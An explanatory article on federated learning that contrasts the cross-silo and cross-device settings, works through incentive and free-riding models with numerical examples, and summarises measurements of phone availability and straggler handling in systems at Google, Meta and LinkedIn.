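# Cross-silo and cross-device federated learning: how scale and uneven hardware change the incentive problem

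## What separates cross-silo from cross-device federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, called clients, without gathering the data in one place. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central computer, which combines them and sends out the improved model for another round. Both this computer and the organisation that runs it are called the server. A client can be a hospital with its patients' scans, or a phone with a record of what its owner has typed.

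Researchers at Google introduced and named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), which focused on phones. What people type and photograph is often too private or too bulky to copy to a data centre, but a keyboard or photo app would learn more from it than from any public dataset. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists next-word prediction, emoji suggestion and smart reply among the Android features that Google has trained this way, and speech recognition for Siri among Apple's. It also lists hospitals that train together on medical records and banks that train fraud detectors together.

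Phones and hospitals can run the same algorithm, but the two settings differ in how many clients there are, whether the server can identify them, and whether they will still be available in an hour.

### One round of federated averaging

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training means adjusting them a little at a time so that the model makes fewer errors on examples. Federated averaging, the algorithm of the 2016 paper, spreads that work over a series of rounds. One round goes like this:

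1. The server picks the clients for the round, the cohort, and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains the model on its own examples, often in several passes.
3. Each client returns its new parameters, or just the difference from the old ones.
4. The server takes a weighted average of the results, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

Write $w_{t+1}^k$ for the parameters that client $k$ returns in round $t$, $n_k$ for the number of examples it holds, and $S_t$ for the cohort. With each client weighted by its share of the cohort's data, the new model is

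$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

Suppose three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples train a model with a single parameter, currently 2.0, and return 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5. The new value is their average weighted by number of examples, 0.1 × 3.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.8. The client with the most data has the most influence, so a client could gain influence by overstating how much data it has.

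The second step reduces communication by having clients do more work between exchanges. Sending a model back and forth is slow (McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 megabyte per second or less), while computation on a phone takes very little time by comparison. In their experiments, the extra work between exchanges cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with averaging after every training step.

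Averaging separately trained models does not always work. The same researchers trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 examples and averaged each pair. The average was bad when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. In federated averaging, clients always start from the same parameters, because the server sends them all the same model at the start of each round.

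With phones, the first and fourth steps need extra rules. A phone typically reports to the server only when it is plugged in, idle and on unmetered wi-fi, so that training does not drain the battery or slow the device. Once enough phones have reported, the server can drop the stragglers, the clients that finish too late.

### The two settings side by side

The terms "cross-device" and "cross-silo" come from a long survey that grew out of a 2019 workshop at Google. In it, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, set out how the two settings typically differ. (A silo, in this usage, is a store of data that its owner keeps apart from everyone else's.)

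| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Organisations such as hospitals or banks, or data centres in different regions | Phones and other consumer devices |
| Number of clients | Typically 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
| Availability | Nearly all clients, nearly always | A fraction at any moment, often changing with the time of day |
| Identity | The server can address each client by name | No client identifiers |
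| Participation | Potentially every round, with memory of earlier rounds | Probably once per training task, with no memory |
| Reliability | Relatively few failures | 5% or more of a round's clients fail or drop out |
| Usual bottleneck | Computation or communication | Communication |
| Division of the data | By example or by feature | By example |

The last row covers how the data is divided between parties. It is divided by example when the parties hold the same kinds of record about different people, as two hospitals with different patients do. It is divided by feature when they hold different information about the same people, as a bank and a shop with the same customers do. Division by feature requires a different training procedure, in which the parties exchange intermediate results. Phones do not use this procedure.

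Avent and colleagues also give orders of magnitude for the cross-device case. The population is 1 million to 10 billion devices, of which 100,000 to 10 million take part in training. Each round uses 50 to 5,000 devices, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

At this scale, any one phone contributes very little to the model. Suppose an app runs on 200 million phones and trains with 1,000 phones a round for 2,000 rounds. At most 2 million phones, or 1% of the total, ever take part, and each supplies about a thousandth of the average in any round it joins. In a consortium of ten hospitals of equal size, each supplies a tenth of the average in every round, so the others will notice if one leaves.

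These descriptions cover typical cases. Avent and colleagues call the two settings examples and say the list is not exhaustive. Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, add others, such as vehicles on the road, and warn that their practical advice leans towards mobile devices and Google's system. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) still distinguishes cross-silo learning, with two to a hundred organisations, from cross-device learning, with potentially millions of devices. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo projects. One platform developer would happily have given the two settings separate names because "the challenges are so different."

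The cross-silo label can mislead in cases that fall between the two. One company with data centres in several countries counts as cross-silo, but its silos are not rivals and nobody has to persuade them to join. *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026) sorts phones into silos by type of device, and each silo combines its phones' results before contacting the server. The study uses this setup partly to avoid assumptions about battery, connection and availability, a reasonable choice for a question about differences in the data. But "cross-silo" here describes a simulation, not data owned by a handful of institutions, so a result about incentives among institutions would not carry over.

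### Two definitions

After federated learning spread beyond phones, it needed a broader definition, and most later work quotes the one from Avent and colleagues. They define it as machine learning in which several clients work on a problem under the coordination of a central server, while each client's raw data stays where it is, "not exchanged or transferred." Clients send only focused updates, which contain the minimum information the task needs, and the server should combine these updates as early as it can.

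That definition turns on location. In 2024 a group at Google proposed to drop location as the criterion. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, kept the clients and the coordinating service but replaced the rule about raw data. A complete system, they wrote, should leave clients in full control of three things: their data, the set of programs that may use it, and how far those programs anonymise what they release. It should also give the people behind the data suitable transparency and control. Behind this stand four principles:

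- users can see and control how a system uses their data;
- every part of the system handles as little data as possible;
- whatever the system releases is anonymous in a formal sense;
- outsiders can verify all of these claims.

The group summed up the change as "prioritizing privacy principles over computation placement."

Google proposed the wider definition of federated learning for practical reasons. Phones could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has, and users could not check what happened on the server. Under the new definition, a phone may upload its raw training data in encrypted form if only approved programs can ever open it. Google now trains models for its Gboard keyboard this way. Such a system hardly counts as federated learning under the 2019 definition, so Google needed the wider one for its own product. That does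 not make the privacy argument wrong, but a reader who sees "federated" on a product can no longer conclude that the data never left the phone.

### Unequal clients

System heterogeneity is the difference among clients in computing power, connection, battery and software. It causes stragglers and dropouts, mainly in cross-device learning. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) argue in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* that it matters little among institutions, which tend to have ample computing power and stable networks.

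Both settings have statistical heterogeneity, meaning that data differ from client to client. Clients may hold very different amounts of data, or different kinds. Pictures of kangaroos come mostly from Australia, and a hospital's cases reflect the age and wealth of its district. Sometimes the same input has different right answers, as when two people would finish the same sentence differently. A single averaged model may then suit nobody very well. Huang and colleagues think this matters more for institutions, because a wrong diagnosis does more harm than a wrong next-word prediction.

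On phones, the two kinds of inequality are linked. Most phones meet the conditions for training at night, when they are charging at home, so the time of day determines which part of the world supplies the data. McMahan and colleagues noted that American and British English speakers would plug in their phones at different times. Using whichever phones are ready therefore also affects which dialect the training data contains.

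### Keeping updates private

Leaving raw data with the client does not by itself keep it private. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes how a single client's update can reveal a great deal about that client to the server, and how even the combined model can encode individual data. Three tools address these leaks, and each affects the information a server has for selecting or rewarding clients.

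Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Every masked update looks like noise, but the masks cancel in the sum. The usual guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol, even if it tries to infer individual updates from what it receives. Daly and colleagues note that a malicious server could insert its own messages and so isolate one person's data.

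Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one client's data can change what the system releases. The system caps the size of each update and adds random noise. Apart from a tiny allowance for failure, including a client's data can then make any outcome at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely as leaving it out. Google launched more than thirty Gboard language models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. An ε of 0.994 allows a factor of about 2.7, while 13.69 allows a factor of nearly 900,000. The formal guarantee at 13.69 is therefore very weak, though the models may leak less in practice than it allows.

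A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot access. It can issue a cryptographic fingerprint of the software inside it, which a phone can check before sending any data. However, Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, write that researchers regularly find side channels, or ways to infer the contents from outside, and expect them to find more. Their design for collecting statistics from phones adds secure aggregation inside the protected hardware so that a breach of one layer does not expose anyone's data.

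### A game with three hospitals

So far we have assumed that clients take part. We can use game theory to analyze whether they would choose to, and a small invented example introduces most of the terms we need.

Suppose three hospitals are considering training a model together. Each would spend 4 units of money to prepare and contribute its records. Each additional contribution makes the model more valuable, but by less than the one before, and all three hospitals receive the model whether or not they contribute.

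| Hospitals contributing | Value of the model to each | Net gain of a contributor | Net gain of a non-contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | – |

If all three hospitals contribute, each gains 6. But a hospital that withholds its records while the other two contribute gains 8. This is free-riding, which means using the shared model while giving little or nothing to it. Once one hospital withholds its records, a second gains 5 by doing the same but only 4 by contributing. The last hospital still contributes, because a gain of 1 is better than having no model. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no hospital can do better by changing only its own choice. The hospitals gain 11 in total, compared with 18 if all three had contributed.

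Published models reach the same kind of result under more general assumptions. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan show in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022) that if every client receives the full model unconditionally, almost none contributes any data. In the game that *Alliance Makes Difference?* (2022) analyses, it is an equilibrium for no one to contribute, though everyone would be better off if all did. Both results are theorems about clients who weigh only their own costs and benefits, not observations of hospitals.

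Under an added rule, a hospital that holds back pays 3, and the contributors share the money. Holding back while the others contribute then brings 8 − 3 = 5, which is less than the 6 from contributing. Contributing is now the better choice whatever the others do. The payments sum to zero, a condition known as budget balance, so the scheme needs no outside money. A sponsor could also get all three hospitals to contribute by paying each contributor 3, but this would cost 9.

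A scheme must also satisfy individual rationality, meaning that no client is worse off for taking part. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) compares taking part with training alone, a standard at least as strict as requiring only that no client end up with a loss. A hospital that trains alone on its own records gains 5 − 4 = 1. The three contributing hospitals easily exceed that, but an entry fee of 5.5 would leave each of them with 0.5, and they would do better alone.

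The rule works in theory because the hospitals are assumed to be identical and everyone can see who contributed. Real records differ in quality, so a hospital could supply only its least useful ones and still claim to have contributed.

### Incentive, selection and valuation

Three design problems follow. The incentive problem is how to get clients to contribute, whether through payment, a better model, a contract or no reward. The selection problem is which clients to use, either in a given round or in the whole project. The valuation problem is how to measure what each client contributed. The best-known tool for this is the Shapley value, which averages what a client adds over all the orders in which the clients could join.

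Evaluating contributions, distributing rewards and selecting clients are separate decisions, although a reward often depends on a measurement and a server may pick the clients it rates highly. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) separates the evaluation of contributions from the distribution of rewards, and Huang and colleagues treat client selection as a matter of efficiency, distinct from both. A server can pay every client a flat fee without measuring anything, or choose phones by battery level without paying anyone. It can also value contributions well and still fail to attract the clients it most needs.

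The importance of each problem also differs between the two settings. When ten hospitals train together, all of them can join every round, so the only selection decision is whom to admit at the start. The hard part is then deciding what each hospital contributed and what it should get in return, especially if they compete for the same patients. With phones, the server has to select participants in every round. Valuing their contributions is difficult because the phones are anonymous and secure aggregation hides their individual updates. Huang and colleagues doubt that some phone applications raise the incentive problem at all, since training for next-word prediction, for example, is built into the app and runs automatically, which leaves the owner little to negotiate.

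## Why do client numbers and model ownership change the reason to contribute?

In the usual cross-device case, the company that runs the server starts the training and owns the finished model. Phone owners may get better typing suggestions, but they have no share in the model and no say in how it is used, so a company that needs their help is buying a service. In the cross-silo case, the hospitals or banks that train the model also own it and use it in their own work. Tang and Wong point out in *An Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* that this makes each organization both a producer and a consumer.

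Model ownership determines who could pay contributors. A company that owns the model can pay phone owners out of what the model earns. In a consortium, the server is often a third party that only coordinates, so it gains nothing from the model and has no reason to pay for it. If the members want one member to do more, they have to pay that member themselves. Huang and colleagues add that the server usually sets the rewards for devices, while organisations can negotiate theirs and write them into a binding contract.

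### Is a shared model open to everyone?

Tang and Wong treat members' contributions as a public good. No member can exclude another from using them, and one member's use doesn't leave less for the rest. Their example of a public good is a radio broadcast. A member that does no training still gets the model that the others trained.

In Tang and Wong's analysis, members contribute computing power, and the server waits for every member before it starts the next round. Suppose ten hospitals have 30 days and each round takes an hour, enough for 720 rounds. If one hospital halves the computing power it assigns, its part of each round takes two hours, and all ten hospitals get only 360 rounds. By their formula, the gap between the model's error and the lowest achievable error then nearly doubles. A server that trains on phones avoids this by dropping phones that are too slow.

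The contract determines whether outsiders can use a jointly owned model. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) assumes, like Tang and Wong, that every client benefits regardless of effort. Alkarmi and colleagues assume that a client that stays out gets nothing from the others' data.

Some drug companies have chosen the second arrangement. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* describes a group of nine companies, with Apheris, a federated-learning firm, supplying the technology as a neutral party. Members choose which projects to join, and each project's participants receive and own the model it produces. In the first project, five companies trained OpenFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, on more than 20,000 private structures. The resulting model beat the strongest public model tested by at least 10 percentage points on two measures of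 accuracy. It also beat every model trained on a single partner's data, which matters more here because each company would otherwise train alone.

A rule like this stops outsiders from free-riding, but not participants who contribute very little, unless the contract also sets a minimum.

### One client in ten, one in a million

A simple model, invented for illustration, isolates the effect of numbers. Suppose that the trained model's error is

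$$e = \frac{a}{\sqrt{D}},$$

where $D$ is the total number of training samples and $a$ is a constant that reflects how hard the task is. Four times as much data halves the error. Karimireddy and colleagues use a curve of this shape in their own examples, as a simplified form of a standard statistical bound.

If $n$ equal clients supply the data and one leaves, the error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$. This is an increase of about 5.4% with 10 clients, but only about 0.00005% with a million, which is too small for any client to notice, including the one that left.

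Now suppose that each client values a unit of error reduction at $v$ and pays $k$ for every sample it supplies, whether in labelling work, electricity or privacy risk. One more sample lowers the error by about $a/(2D^{3/2})$, so it is worth $va/(2D^{3/2})$ to the client that supplies it. The client goes on adding samples while this exceeds $k$ and stops when the two are equal:

$$\frac{va}{2D^{3/2}} = k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_{\text{eq}} = \left(\frac{va}{2k}\right)^{2/3}.$$

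The total amount of data the clients collect, $D_{\text{eq}}$, does not depend on how many clients there are. It equals what a single client would collect alone, because once the others have supplied that much, no client finds another sample worth collecting.

For the group, though, one more sample is worth $n$ times as much, because all $n$ clients enjoy the lower error. The social optimum, the amount of data that gives the clients the largest total benefit after costs, satisfies

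$$\frac{nva}{2D^{3/2}} = k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_{\text{opt}} = n^{2/3}\, D_{\text{eq}}.$$

That is 4.6 times the equilibrium amount for 10 clients and 10,000 times for a million. The table gives figures for $a = 10$, a cost of $1 per sample, and a value to each client of $2,000 per percentage point of error removed.

| | 10 clients | 1,000,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Total samples in equilibrium | 10,000 | 10,000 |
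| Error in equilibrium | 10% | 10% |
| Total samples at the social optimum | about 46,400 | 100,000,000 |
| Samples per client at the social optimum | about 4,640 | 100 |
| Error at the social optimum | 4.6% | 0.1% |

If the ten clients split the work equally in both cases, moving to the optimum would cost each client about $3,600 more and reduce its error by an amount worth about $10,700. The table depends only on the ratio of $v$ to $k$, so it would look the same with 20 cents per percentage point and a hundredth of a cent per sample. Those values are more realistic for phone owners, none of whom would value a percentage point at $2,000.

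Karimireddy and colleagues prove that when costs differ between clients, only the client with the lowest costs contributes data, and it contributes as much as it would have collected alone. They imagine a government that orders makers of self-driving cars to share their data. Each maker would respond by collecting less, and they would all end up with about as much data as before. A task too expensive for any single client would also stay undone, even if many clients could have shared the cost.

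The accuracy lost to this shortfall depends on how quickly more data improves the model. Alkarmi and colleagues use a learning curve with an adjustable exponent $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If the error is $a/D^{\beta}$, the optimal amount of data is $n^{1/(1+\beta)}$ times the equilibrium amount. At $\beta = 0.1$, where extra data helps slowly, a million clients should supply about 285,000 times as much data as they do in equilibrium. Doing so would reduce the error only by a factor of 3.5, compared with 100 in the table.

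All this assumes that one client's sample is as good as another's. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* drops that assumption and lets each client care about performance on its own kind of data. Some clients then free-ride while others contribute too much, and the total cost can be far higher than under full cooperation. A central planner would also struggle to find the lowest-cost set of contributions because the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

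### Why phones take part anyway

By this arithmetic almost no phone would ever train anything, yet Google and Apple do train models on phones.

Low cost is part of the explanation, since training runs under conditions that spare the owner's battery and data plan. But with enough clients, even a very low cost is too high. For the clients in the table to supply the optimal amount unprompted, their cost per sample would have to fall from $1 to $1/n. That is 10 cents with ten clients, but with a million it is a ten-thousandth of a cent, which even a vague worry about privacy would outweigh.

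Participation by default probably matters more. When training is built into the app, the owner contributes without deciding to, and at most decides whether to look for a setting that turns it off. That choice depends on the tiny burden of training and the small nuisance of looking. The value of the model does not affect it, so the free-riding calculation no longer applies. This does not show that owners would have agreed if asked. Default participation also does not help hospitals, where somebody has to prepare the records and sign a contract.

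A single buyer also changes the result. If one company captures the whole gain from a better model, $nv$ per unit of error removed, and pays clients exactly their cost of $k$ per sample, it buys data until $nva/(2D^{3/2}) = k$, which is the social optimum. If it captures only a quarter of the gain, because users or rivals get the rest, it buys about 40% of the optimal amount.

The clients no longer need to care about the model, only about the payment. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) analyses such a case as a Stackelberg game, in which the server sets terms first and the clients respond. Free-riding is no longer an equilibrium when the server pays clients by a score instead of rewarding everyone through the model's accuracy. If the cost of effort is too high, though, nobody taking part can still be an equilibrium.

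Large numbers of clients also give the buyer of their data more bargaining power. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, study a company that collects data from consumers and resells the information. Because each consumer's data help predict what others will do, the company loses little if one person refuses, so it can buy the data cheaply. As the number of consumers grows, the company captures the total value of the information. The theory concerns consumers' preferences in a product market, but the same logic applies to phones. If a phone's departure raises the error by 0.00005%, its owner has little reason to contribute for free and little power to demand a good price.

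### What a million dollars buys

A $1 million reward budget would give 10 silos $100,000 each, which could pay for a good deal of data preparation, but it would give 10 million phones 10 cents each.

The cost of making a payment does not shrink along with the payment. If fees, customer support and fraud checks come to 5 cents per phone, they use up half the budget, and at 10 cents they use up all of it. With ten silos, even $10,000 of legal and accounting work for each would take only a tenth of the budget. These overheads are invented, but realistic figures would probably give similar proportions.

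A company could spend more, or concentrate the money on fewer phones, as some pricing schemes for devices do. It could also reward clients with something other than money. Karimireddy and colleagues rule out payments in their scheme because handling them adds complexity, and instead give more accurate models to clients that contribute more.

### When another participant makes the model worse

In the illustration, an extra client can only help. A product has a network effect when its value depends on how many people use it, as with a telephone. Training a model together can have a similar effect, and each client then decides whether to join based on what it expects the others to do. *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game* (2023) studies clients who share one expectation about how many will join. If the server doesn't intervene, participation settles at a level that matches that expectation,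 so a group could stay small because everyone expected it to.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*, criticise that work for assuming that more participants always improve the model. They derive a formula for the error of a linear model trained by $K$ participants, where participant $j$ holds $D_j$ samples:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{d\gamma^2}{K^2} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{1}{D_j} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\sigma^2 .$$

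Here $d$ is the number of features in the data, $\gamma^2$ measures random noise in the samples, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the clients' data differ. The first term is error from noise, which averaging reduces. The second is error from mixing clients who need different models. It is zero for a client training alone and grows towards $\sigma^2$ as others join.

If every participant holds the same number of samples $D$, the formula simplifies to

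$$\varepsilon = \sigma^2 + \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{d\gamma^2}{D} - \sigma^2\right).$$

The fraction $d\gamma^2/D$ is the error a client would have if it trained alone. Every extra participant helps if this error is larger than $\sigma^2$ and hurts if it is smaller. Clients with little data therefore benefit from training with others, while clients with plenty of data and unusual needs do better alone.

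When clients have unequal amounts of data, the effect of adding more clients of one kind can also change direction, as Li and colleagues had already described in *Social Welfare Maximization for Federated Learning with Network Effects* (2024). Adding clients with a lot of data may help at first and then hurt, once their differences outweigh the reduction in noise, while adding clients with little data may do the reverse.

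The second pattern can appear even when all the data come from the same source, so that $\sigma^2 = 0$. If five participants have 300 samples each and a sixth joins with 50, the error rises by 53% according to the formula. The error returns to its original level only when 20 such newcomers have joined.

That result depends on how the server averages. The formula gives each participant equal weight, so a client with 50 samples has as much influence as one with 300. Federated averaging usually weights clients by how much data they have. With those weights and the same noise, the error from noise would be $d\gamma^2$ divided by the total number of samples, and the newcomer would lower it by about 3%. Part of the harm from small clients therefore comes from equal weighting, and a server could remove that part without paying anybody. The harm from clients whose data really differ is harder to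 remove.

### Letting customers pay for the training

To get the right clients to train, Li and colleagues let clients buy the finished model as an alternative to joining the training or staying out. A non-profit platform spends all of the buyers' money on rewards for the clients who train. A hospital with few records or slow computers can then get the model without helping to train it, and its payment helps cover other clients' costs.

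The platform sets the price and the rewards using a rule called SWAN (Social Welfare maximization with Application-aware and Network effects). It first determines which clients should train to give the greatest total benefit, within any error limit the application requires. If the clients' data are similar enough, the best plan is for either all or none of the clients with a given data size to train. If the data differ a lot, only clients with large datasets train, and perhaps not all of them.

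The rule then sets payments that leave every client with the same net gain, whether it trains or buys. Suppose ten clients each value the model at 10, and the best plan has four of them train at a cost of 5 each. The total benefit is 10 × 10 − 4 × 5 = 80, or 8 per client. Each buyer pays 2, for a net gain of 10 − 2 = 8. Each participant receives 3, for a net gain of 10 − 5 + 3 = 8. The six buyers pay 12 in total, which equals what the four participants receive, so the budget balances.

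A client that is equally well off whether it trains or buys still has a reason to train. The size of the equal share depends on how many clients of each kind train, and it is largest under the best plan, so a participant that switched to buying would shrink both the total and its own share. In the all-or-none case, the first small clients to join make the model worse. The rule also helps small clients get past this stage, which they might never do without it.

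To apply this rule, however, the platform must know what training costs each kind of client, because the reward covers that cost, and a client could gain by exaggerating it. The platform must also keep the model from clients that have neither trained nor paid, so SWAN does not work for a true public good. Tang and Wong instead propose a payment mechanism for institutions in which everyone gets the model and money moves between the members.

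Li and colleagues tested their scheme on 20 Raspberry Pis, which are single-board computers, connected by wi-fi to a desktop server. Ten held small datasets, five held medium ones and five held large ones. In a handwritten digit recognition task, the researchers kept five clients with large datasets and added clients with small ones. The measured error rose and then fell, as the formula predicts. Results from a more complex network, which read house numbers from photographs, also followed the predicted trends.

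With purchases allowed, the total benefit on the digit task was up to 352% higher than the best possible result of ordinary federated learning, and the platform's outside spending was up to 93% lower. On a harder image task with very uneven data, the benefit was up to 110% higher and the spending up to 100% lower. Because only participants get the model in ordinary federated learning, much of the improvement must come from giving it to more clients, which costs almost nothing once the model exists. SWAN also did better than two rival payment rules with the same buying option, especially when training was expensive, but the percentages above do not measure that advantage.

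The researchers also chose how much a better model was worth. In their formula, value is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-16}$, so a model with 10% less error is 5.4 times as valuable. Few applications are likely to be that sensitive to error. The computers did real training, but no owner had to decide, with money at stake, whether to join, buy or stay out.

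## How unevenly do phones take part, and how much of this can system design remove?

A phone can miss training even when its owner has no objection, because it is in use, off its charger, or too slow to finish before the training round ends. Google, Meta and LinkedIn have measured parts of this problem. Some of the unevenness comes from how their systems organise training, and engineers have removed much of that part. The rest depends on how people use their phones and on their internet connections.

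### Whom the eligibility rules leave out

In Google's system, Android's job scheduler starts the training program only when a phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. The program stops as soon as one of these conditions fails.

These rules limit the burden on owners, but they also exclude people. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019) noted in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, their description of Google's production system, that most people in some countries rarely have access to an unmetered network. Google also limited training to phones with a recent version of Android and at least 2 gigabytes of memory. Someone with a cheap phone and only mobile data could use the finished model but had no influence on it.

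Because of these rules, participation also depends on the time of day. Yang, Andrew and colleagues (*Applied Federated Learning*, 2018) trained a model that decides when Google's Gboard keyboard should show a search suggestion. They aimed for 100 phones per round and needed at least 80, and 80% of those had to report within two minutes. Training moved quickly around midnight in North America and almost stopped around noon.

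The phones that did train during the North American day differed from those the team wanted. The team had tried to limit training to American and Canadian users by language and country setting, but many phones in India have the American setting by default, and evening in India is daytime in North America. Other phones that trained by day may have been older ones with worn batteries. The model's measured error rose during the day and fell at night because the phones testing it by day differed from those of its intended users.

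### Inviting more phones than the server needs

By 2019, about 10 million phones a day were active in Google's system, and up to 10,000 of them took part at the same time. In a mostly American population, participation varied fourfold over 24 hours. On average, 6% to 10% of the phones in a round dropped out because an error occurred, the connection failed or the owner picked up the phone.

To avoid waiting for phones that might never respond, the server typically invited 30% more phones than it needed and closed the round once enough had reported. If it needs 100 results, for example, it invites 130 phones. Between 8 and 13 drop out, leaving 117 to 122 that could finish. The server uses the first 100 results and doesn't use the work of the other 17 to 22 phones.

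When the server invites 130 phones for 100 places, at most 77% of sessions can succeed. In Google's logs for one group of phones, the phone trained and delivered its result in 75% of sessions. In 22%, it finished training but the server rejected the result as too late, and in 2% something interrupted it. Most of the waste therefore came from deliberately inviting extra phones to finish sooner. Slow phones had their work wasted more often than fast ones, because the server used whichever results came first.

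Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that their eligibility rules could bias a model. They guarded against this by testing each finished model on live users before releasing it, and they had not yet seen a problem. Such a test can catch a model that is worse on average but could easily miss one that is worse only for a small group.

### A week of data from 136,000 phones

Google published only summary figures. For *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020) recorded when 136,000 phones were charging, in use or on wi-fi during one week in early 2020. They collected the data through a keyboard app whose users lived mainly in Southeast Asia and Latin America. They then simulated federated training on phones whose availability followed these records.

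In the simulations, the most active 30% of phones did 81% of the computing, compared with 54% if every phone had always been available. More than 30% of phones had not taken part by the time the model reached its target accuracy. Even with the best choice of deadline, an average of 11.6% of the selected phones failed to deliver a result. Owners using their phones caused 46% of interruptions, unplugging caused 37% and a change of network caused 18%.

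The researchers also removed one kind of difference between phones at a time to see which mattered more. For next-word prediction, differences in availability lowered accuracy by 9.5% in relative terms, while differences in hardware lowered it by only 0.4%. Yet hardware caused more failures, 14% against 2.5%. A slow phone may fail in one round and succeed in another, but the model learns nothing from the typing of someone whose phone is almost never available. The simulation may understate the effect of hardware, though, because it represented more than a thousand types of phone by the measured speeds of just three.

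Phones are also available only briefly. In *REFL*, Abdelmoniem, Sahu and colleagues (2023) analysed the same recordings and found that up to 70% of phones were available for less than ten minutes at a time, and half for no more than five. A round of next-word training at Google took two or three minutes, so a phone that had to wait for a round to start could easily miss it. According to *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure* (2026), most phones in the recordings were available for less than 40% of the time between their first and last appearance. The two findings are compatible if phones spend many short spells on the charger and a few long ones overnight.

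The phones that qualify still differ greatly in speed. *FedScale* (Lai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) combined speed tests of many phone models with network measurements from more than 100,000 mobile users. Even among phones with more than 2 gigabytes of memory and a wi-fi connection, both computing speed and connection speed differed by a factor of ten or more.

*FLINT* (Wang, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many LinkedIn users' phones would qualify for a demanding training task. 70% were on wi-fi, 34% had a battery at least 80% full, and 93% ran an operating system released since September 2019. Only 22% met all three conditions. This is the product of the three shares, so the conditions must be nearly independent, and adding the battery requirement, for example, cuts the pool to about a third of its size. The number of available phones also fell to 15% of its weekly peak at the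 quietest times.

### Training without rounds at Meta

To deal with slow phones, Meta gave up synchronised rounds. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that trained a next-word model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. Training time varied more than 100-fold between phones, because some are slower and some hold far more data. When the server waited for all 1,000 phones in a round, the average round took 21 times as long as the average phone needed.

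Papaya can instead train asynchronously, so no phone has to wait for another. Each phone downloads the current model, trains it and sends back its changes, and another phone immediately takes its place. The server collects the changes and updates the model whenever it has enough, for example after every 100 results while 1,300 phones are training. By the time a slow phone finishes, the server may have updated the model several times. The slow phone's result still counts, but the server gives it less weight the more out of date it is.

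The researchers compared this method with ordinary rounds after a million results from phones. They measured perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave a reader as uncertain as the model is.

| Method | Perplexity, all phones | Perplexity, phones with the most data | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds that wait for every phone | 68.4 | 47.8 | 131 hours |
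| Rounds that invite 30% extra phones | 73.0 | 73.2 | 19 hours |
| Asynchronous training | 57.3 | 38.5 | 18 hours |

Inviting extra phones made training seven times faster, but it raised perplexity by 53% for the phones with the most data (the 99th percentile). These phones take longest to train, so the server often discarded their results. If a better keyboard is the owners' only reward, those with the most data to contribute lost the most. *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning* (2024) describes a similar hypothetical harm, in which a speech recogniser makes more errors in some dialects because the server dropped slow phones.

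Asynchronous training was just as fast and avoided this bias. It also updates the model more often for the same number of results. Huba and colleagues attribute about half of its speed advantage over rounds with extra phones to these more frequent updates and the rest to the absence of bias.

Training without rounds created a privacy problem, because the usual form of secure aggregation needs a fixed group of phones that stay in contact until the end. In Papaya, each phone adds random numbers to its update to hide it, then sends the result to the server. The phone also sends the 16-byte seed that generated those numbers to a trusted execution environment, which adds up the random numbers across phones so that the server can subtract the total. The server can recover only the combined update, and the phones don't have to coordinate with each other.

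Papaya's phones still had to be idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and had to finish within four minutes. Asynchronous training stops fast phones from crowding out slow ones, but it doesn't help phones that are rarely available.

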